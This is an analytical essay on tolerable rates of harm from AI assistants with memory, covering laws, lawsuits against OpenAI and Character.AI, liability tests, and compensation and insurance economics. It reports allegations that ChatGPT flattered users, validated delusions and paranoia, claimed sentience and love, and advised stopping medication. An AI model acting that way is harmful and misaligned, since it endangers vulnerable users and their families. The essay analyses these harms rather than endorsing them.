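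A feature that nobody relies on yet should face a stricter limit. For example, HSE advises against most new housing near chemical plants where the yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of its limit for the public. It applies different criteria where people are more vulnerable, as in schools and hospitals. Refusing permission costs relatively little compared with changing places where people already live. Similarly, delaying a new form of memory disrupts people less than removing one that hundreds of millions have built into their routines.

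### What developers and laws require

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a limit on the share of users its assistant may seriously harm. Their published percentages, such as OpenAI's estimates of users in distress, are measurements rather than limits.

Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* lists factors the company considers, including likelihood, scale, duration, the people affected and how feasible the harm is to reduce. These are sensible factors for setting a limit, but two people could weigh them and reach very different numbers. The constitution says that Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing and not foster reliance that is against their genuine interest. Under it, dependence is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is a standard for each relationship rather than for the population.

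The constitution also advises Claude to imagine that many different people had sent the same message, and to choose the reply that would be best as a policy for all of them. This works best when Claude knows nothing about the sender. Memory narrows the group of possible senders, since few of the people who might ask about investing in a cousin's restaurant have just lost their job and been called a quitter by their family. The reply that is best for everyone who might ask could be wrong for people with notes like Owen's.

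OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Such a framework can specify how the model should behave, but the company would still have to decide how many failures should stop a release.

The laws most relevant to companion chatbots also regulate conduct. None of the three below, as enacted, sets a tolerated rate.

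Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort a person's behavior in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It applies even if nobody intended this effect. The prohibition is close to the condition that notes revealing a vulnerability must not make harmful replies more likely, and a company cannot avoid it by showing that average harm is low. But courts must decide what counts as "significant" and "reasonably likely", and it is unclear whether loneliness alone would count as a vulnerability.

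New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, includes in its definition of an AI companion the ability to retain information from earlier sessions to personalize a simulated human relationship. Operators must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services, and must remind users that they are not talking to a human. An operator could meet these requirements even if its assistant persuaded users to give up their savings.

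California's SB 243, also from 2025, requires operators to have a protocol to keep companion chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Outsiders could follow this count over time, but it measures referrals rather than harm. It could rise because more users were in crisis or because the software had become better at detecting them.

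## Who bears the cost when a relationship goes wrong

Any limit above zero allows some harmful relationships. The user is usually harmed first, then the family. A developer pays only if somebody sues or threatens to, which may happen a year after the damage.

### The order in which people lose

John Jacquez, a 34-year-old Californian with schizoaffective disorder, is suing OpenAI. According to Futurism, he says he was stable from 2019 to 2024, and he blames ChatGPT for a months-long psychosis, repeated hospital stays, financial distress, physical injury and a damaged reputation. His family was also affected. His sister moved out with her children, whom he used to look after, and he and his brother no longer speak.

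Some victims had no part in the relationship and could not have switched off a feature in the user's account. In August 2025, a former tech worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, a lawsuit claims that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him.

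Hospitals, health insurers and taxpayers often pay next, because treatment can't wait for a court. The developer and its liability insurers come after them.

Relationships that go wrong also affect other users, partly through prices and partly because developers withdraw models they value. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, Jacquez noticed that its replacement responded to him differently, and he began to doubt his delusions. Many other users were distressed to lose GPT-4o, and OpenAI quickly brought it back, then removed it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026.

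Monitoring would have a different drawback. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) quotes his mother as saying that ChatGPT had 23 days to warn her after he raised the subject, and never did. To send such warnings, OpenAI would have to scan teenagers' private conversations, and it would mistakenly alert some parents whose child was only writing a story. Mathias's parents also want OpenAI to restrict minors' access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe. That would protect some children but deprive many others of help with their homework.

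Mathias's family says he had no history of mental illness. If so, a developer that protected only users with a recorded vulnerability would not have protected him.

### Two complaints about memory

Jacquez says his first hospital stay linked to ChatGPT was in September 2024, seven months before the memory upgrade of April 2025, and that he was already in active psychosis when the upgrade arrived. Transcripts in his lawsuit show that within a day of the upgrade, ChatGPT told him it was a sentient spiritual being named "Amari", brought into existence by his theory of the cosmos.

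If he got the upgrade on 10 April, he had it about two weeks before OpenAI released its more flattering version of GPT-4o, so that release cannot explain the change in his case, but memory could. However, the earlier GPT-4o had already been endorsing his ideas, and he was getting worse anyway. Lawsuits, like news reports, leave out the users who got the upgrade and stayed well.

In August, OpenAI changed the model but kept the memory feature, and Jacquez says ChatGPT was then less sycophantic towards him. This suggests his stored history did the most damage when combined with a sycophantic model. But by then he was also reading about other people's crises, which may have helped him as much as the new model did.

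The second complaint concerns Austin Gordon, who died by suicide in 2025, aged 40. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) uses the court documents to describe his years of conversations with ChatGPT. In February 2024 he told it that he loved it, to see what it would say, and it replied that it appreciated him. By 2025 it was answering that it loved him too. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued in January 2026. In her complaint she objects to excessive sycophancy, human-like features, and "memory that stored and referenced user information across conversations", which she says deepened the intimacy.

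OpenAI had changed both the model and its memory between those two replies, so comparing them cannot show which change mattered. Gray may not need to separate the two changes, because she can win if a jury decides that the combination made ChatGPT defective. A verdict in her favor would compensate the family, but an evaluator would learn little from it about memory itself. No court appears to have tested her allegations or Jacquez's.

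### What a plaintiff has to show

An injured person can bring several claims at once. Details vary between US states, but the main claims differ in how much the benefits to other users count.

| Claim | What the court decides | Which way it leans |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whether the company took reasonable care | The average, unless it knew this user was at special risk |
| Design defect: risk-utility | Whether the design's dangers outweigh its benefits, given the alternatives | The average |
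| Design defect: consumer expectations | Whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect | The individual, within limits |
| Failure to warn | Whether the company disclosed the risks it should have | The group at risk |
| Consumer protection | Whether the company misled or treated people unfairly | Depends on what it promised |
| Public nuisance | Whether it unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares | The total harm |

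American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant should have taken a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. With a risk of one in a million, only a cheap precaution passes this test for the average user.

But P and L depend on who is at risk. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*, a 1951 English case, a council had not given goggles to a mechanic with one good eye, and a metal chip blinded him. The House of Lords held that the council owed him more care than it owed his colleagues, because it knew an accident could leave him blind. An assistant with memory puts its developer in a similar position. Perhaps nobody at the company has read Owen's notes, but its software puts them in the prompt. Courts have yet to settle whether that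 counts as knowledge.

Some plaintiffs are trying to avoid this weighing of harms against benefits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the suits against OpenAI rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The word "deliberately" will be hard to apply to software, but if a court accepts that OpenAI broke the law, the violation itself can establish negligence, however many people ChatGPT helped.

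In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the product was defective, whether or not its maker was careful. Under the risk-utility test, one of two that California courts use, the jury weighs the design's benefits to everyone against its dangers and considers whether the maker could have chosen a safer design. If memory is worth $20 a year to the average user and does $5 of expected harm, a victim who argues that ChatGPT should have no memory will probably lose. She has a better chance if she proposes a safer version of memory. If leaving health and debts out of the notes would cost each user $1 in convenience and prevent half the harm, worth $2.50, the existing design fails the test.

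The consumer-expectations test gives much less weight to the satisfied majority. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that Adam Raine's parents rely on this test, arguing that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. The test gives harmed users only limited help, though, because an ordinary customer may never have thought about how an assistant's praise affects someone in psychosis. California also reserves the test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and a jury might need experts to understand a memory system.

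Jacquez says OpenAI failed to warn users of foreseeable risks to their mental health. Courts have dealt with similarly rare victims in allergy cases. Under the usual American rule, a maker must warn of a hidden allergen that affects a substantial number of people, and the more severe the reaction, the smaller that number can be. One user in 100,000 might be enough if the harm is death. A warning leaves the feature intact for everyone else, but it may not reach the people who most need it. Jacquez, for example, says he didn't recognize that he was starting to spiral.

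Once a plaintiff has established liability, the law gives unusually vulnerable people much more protection. A wrongdoer must pay for the harm they caused even if a typical person would have been hurt less, so someone who carelessly knocks a person with a fragile skull must pay for the fracture. OpenAI could not reduce Jacquez's damages by arguing that a healthier user would have laughed at the same messages. It could argue that some of his suffering would have happened anyway, since he had been in hospital three times before he used ChatGPT. If that succeeded, it would owe only for the additional harm. Some courts also restrict the rule for purely emotional injuries by asking whether a person of ordinary sensitivity would have suffered too.

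Proving causation may be the largest obstacle. A plaintiff normally has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. At the world rate used earlier, about 100 in a million users would die by suicide in a year without the assistant. If the assistant causes one more death, 101 families are bereaved. On the statistics alone, each has about a 1% chance of being the one it harmed, so all 101 would lose.

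Transcripts can help identify that one family, and most victims of dangerous products have no comparable record. But transcripts don't always settle whether the product caused the harm. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died in February 2026, allege that ChatGPT coached her to stop her medication and dismissed her symptoms. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death. OpenAI's spokesman called the circumstances "incredibly heartbreaking" and said newer models are better at identifying when someone needs urgent attention.

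### What courts have decided so far

Courts have decided very little about chatbots and haven't settled whether product liability, which traditionally applies to goods and not services, covers them. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that OpenAI's court filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". OpenAI has also asked a Florida federal court to dismiss suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company argued that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information. The families and survivors amended their claims, and *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss those too.

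The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her product claims to proceed. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the judge distinguished allegedly defective features, such as the lack of age checks, from the ideas the chatbot expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

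That ruling only let the case continue. The companies then agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes an agreement in principle covering several families. A settlement can pay a family years earlier than a trial would, but the court makes no finding about whether the chatbot was defective.

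Memory is hard to classify as either a feature or an idea, because the software stores the notes but any harm reaches the user as words. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that plaintiffs treat persistent memory as part of a product's design so that their claims fall outside Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Social media plaintiffs have had some success with this approach. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features. The judge upheld the verdict in June, and Meta expects to overturn it on appeal, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*.

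Even when a court accepts the design argument, a plaintiff may lose because the injury is psychological. In December 2025, a federal court dismissed claims that the gambling company DraftKings had addicted its customers, ruling that product liability in New York requires physical injury. Under that rule, a ChatGPT user who lost his job and marriage because of delusions, but was never physically hurt, might recover no damages.

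Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in California. In February, an order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought twelve of them under one judge. The request for that order describes eight suits, five of them over the deaths of users aged 16 to 48. The suit by Adams's estate has since joined the twelve, while a separate federal suit over the same killing continues. None of the coordinated cases appears to have reached a verdict by early December.

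### When a state is the plaintiff

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the eight complaints. The states allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe even though the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged violence and suicide. They cite ChatGPT's sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to build dependency. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

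OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections "that many other AI products lack", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It added that no system can be perfect and that it wants rules for the whole industry rather than one company.

The states' main claim in these suits is deception, so they don't depend on proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Much depends instead on what "safe" means. OpenAI's statements may well be true if it means that the average user comes to no harm, but they may be false if it means that no child runs a serious risk. American courts generally consider how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand a statement, and a parent who hears that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers is thinking of their own teenager.

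A company could defend itself against a charge of deception by publishing how many users it expects to harm. But plaintiffs in negligence cases would cite that figure as proof that the company knew about the harm. That may be one reason why developers haven't published a rate of harm they would tolerate.

Oregon followed with its own suit on 17 November, seeking at least $2.035 billion. Its attorney general said that no specific incident in the state had prompted the suit, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* reports that the state also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance, a claim traditionally used against problems such as polluted rivers and blocked roads. California made a nuisance claim the day before, but it concerns OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's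 servers, not people's relationships with ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

A company's size matters most in a nuisance claim, because the court considers the effect on the whole public. The court can also order the company to change its conduct, which benefits future users. Penalties go to the state, and a family that wants compensation may still have to bring its own case.

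The states' allegations were unproven when Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) described them on 4 December, and none of the eight suits appears to have led to a judgment or settlement.

### Psychological injury under the new European rules

The European Union has settled by legislation some questions that American courts are still arguing about. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive defines software as a product, so a developer cannot avoid it by calling a chatbot a service. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless.

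Damage under the directive includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A diagnosed psychosis would probably qualify, but ordinary distress would not. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial loss. If Owen invested in the restaurant on an assistant's advice and lost everything, he could claim under the directive only if he also suffered a recognized injury, although national law might allow another claim.

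Courts must judge whether a product is defective by the safety people are entitled to expect. They must consider the specific needs of the group the product is meant for and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A companion chatbot sold to lonely people would face a stricter test than a coding assistant. A general assistant is harder to classify because its developer intends it for almost everyone.

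The rules on evidence may matter even more for memory. A court can order a company to disclose the evidence it holds. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to rebut that presumption. Many users would need help from these rules because they cannot fully reconstruct why ChatGPT gave a particular answer. The company can still generally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

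Injuries from 2025 fall under the older rules. Assistants already on the market fall under the new rules once an update substantially modifies them, which may not take long for ChatGPT.

### Fifty dollars or five

To estimate roughly what full compensation would cost a developer, assume that each harmful relationship costs $5 million and the assistant has 1.2 billion users.

| Harmful relationships in a year | People harmed | Total cost | Cost per user |
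|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | $60 billion | $50 |
| 1 in a million | 1,200 | $6 billion | $5 |

The $5 million is an assumption. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million, which would raise the figures to at least $130 and $13.

OpenAI's finance chief said that annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, or about $25 per user. In September 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that annualized revenue was near $70 billion, or about $58 for each of 1.2 billion users. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Both revenue figures include business customers.

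At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, compensation would cost twice the confirmed revenue per user, or about 86% of the unconfirmed figure. At 1 in a million, it would cost 20% of the confirmed revenue or 9% of the unconfirmed figure, which a company might survive. So a developer that had to pay for all the harm would have a strong reason to reach the lower rate.

But the developer would pay for all the harm only if every victim recovered full damages. If one in ten does, the developer's cost at the higher rate falls from $50 to $5, and the victims bear the other $45. The developer would then pay the same amount as a company ten times safer whose victims all recovered in full. Some harms never lead to a claim, because victims like the woman whose sister stopped expecting her call have no diagnosis or bill to show a court.

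### Three places to put the cost

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should aim to minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to place the cost on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply.

A user can switch memory off, or read the notes and delete the bad ones. But most users don't know how large the risk is, and one who is becoming delusional will find it hard to notice. Relatives may see the change in behavior without seeing the conversations. The developer can test its memory software on thousands of histories, compare versions and correct a fault for everyone at once. It can therefore usually prevent the harm at the least expense, and should usually bear the cost. But someone who deliberately misuses an assistant, for example to track down a former partner, should bear the cost before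 its developer does.

At a rate of 1 in a million, a developer that pays the full cost of the harm gains from any safeguard that eliminates it for less than $5 per user. If all the risk falls on an identifiable 1% of users, the expected cost is $500 for each of them and nothing for the rest. Expensive protection for them is then worthwhile, and the other users need not notice it.

The same arithmetic also gives the developer a reason to get rid of vulnerable users. A user who brings in $58 but adds $500 of expected liability is unprofitable, and refusing to serve her may be cheaper than protecting her. Laws against disability discrimination could prevent some refusals, but a history of debt or loneliness isn't a disability. A regulator that made developers pay for harm would also have to check whom they were turning away.

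Insurance spreads the cost over time and among companies. If 1,200 users were harmed each year on average, independently of one another, the total would normally vary by only about 35, so an insurer could set a premium with confidence. Moody's suggests that if AI spreads slowly, as a normal technology, its risks will be a kind that casualty insurers know well.

Suppose instead that the harm comes from one bad update each decade that harms 12,000 people, so the average is still 1,200 a year. The insurer would face $60 billion in claims that year and none in the other nine. It would probably cap its payments or exclude such events, and the victims would be left with whatever the developer could afford.

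An insurer can also improve safety by inspecting the memory software and charging more if the software saves users' plans but drops the assistant's warnings. This works only if each company's premium depends on its own record, because under a flat premium careful companies subsidize careless ones. Insurers would have the same reason as developers to avoid vulnerable users.

The third possibility is a fund that pays without proof of fault. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since 1988. Its money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants must generally apply to the fund before suing a manufacturer. An official table lists injuries and time limits, and the fund presumes that the vaccine caused any listed injury that appears within its limit. For the current rotavirus vaccines, the table includes intussusception that begins within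 21 days.

That table works because vaccination happens on a known date and doctors can diagnose the injury. A relationship with a chatbot has no equivalent of the 21 days. If the fund paid $5 million to every family of a user who died by suicide, it would pay in 101 cases per million users and need $505 per user, though the assistant caused only one of those deaths. It could instead pay each family about $49,500, for the 1% chance that the assistant was responsible. The levy would then be $5 per user and the total would match the loss the assistant caused, but the family it harmed would receive a hundredth of its loss.

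A flat levy also gives companies no reason to be safer than their rivals. Congress created the vaccine fund partly because lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of a market that public health depended on. The public had grounds to share the cost because one child's vaccination protects other children, whereas a chatbot's memory of one user's preferences doesn't protect anyone else.

On balance, developers should pay for harm that reviewers or courts can trace to their assistants' conduct, and the law should require them to carry enough insurance to cover it. A fund would be more useful in other cases, such as when a developer has gone bankrupt or deleted the records a family needed.

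### Whether payment makes the tail acceptable

If compensation always left victims no worse off, little would seem to remain of the objection to judging by the average. Each victim's score, x_i, would rise back to zero or above, so there would be no harmful relationships to count. Compensation roughly achieves this for someone who loses $5,000 to bad advice and quickly gets it back with interest.

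In the worst relationships, money cannot always compensate the person harmed. Gordon's mother might receive a large sum, but Gordon cannot. Money could pay for Jacquez's treatment but may not bring his brother back. The $5 million figure comes from average-case reasoning, because officials estimate the value of preventing a death from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Someone who would pay $5 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death would not necessarily accept $5 million to die.

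A duty to pay for harm is also different from permission to cause it. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to another man's dock during a storm, and the waves drove the ship against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently and still made the shipowner pay for the damage. Few people would say a captain acted acceptably if he saved his ship by risking a dockworker's life, the worker died, and the captain then compensated the widow.

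In 1972, Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished liability rules from property rules. Under a liability rule, someone may take or damage what belongs to another if they pay a price that a court sets. Under a property rule, they need the owner's consent first. A capped mean combined with compensation resembles a liability rule below the cap. Above the cap it is stricter than either rule, because the company may not exceed the cap, however much it pays.

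Without a cap, the number of people a company could harm would depend on how much it earned. A company with revenue of $25 per user could not afford to compensate 1 user in 100,000, but one that sold the same assistant to bankers for $2,000 a year could do so with 2.5% of its revenue.
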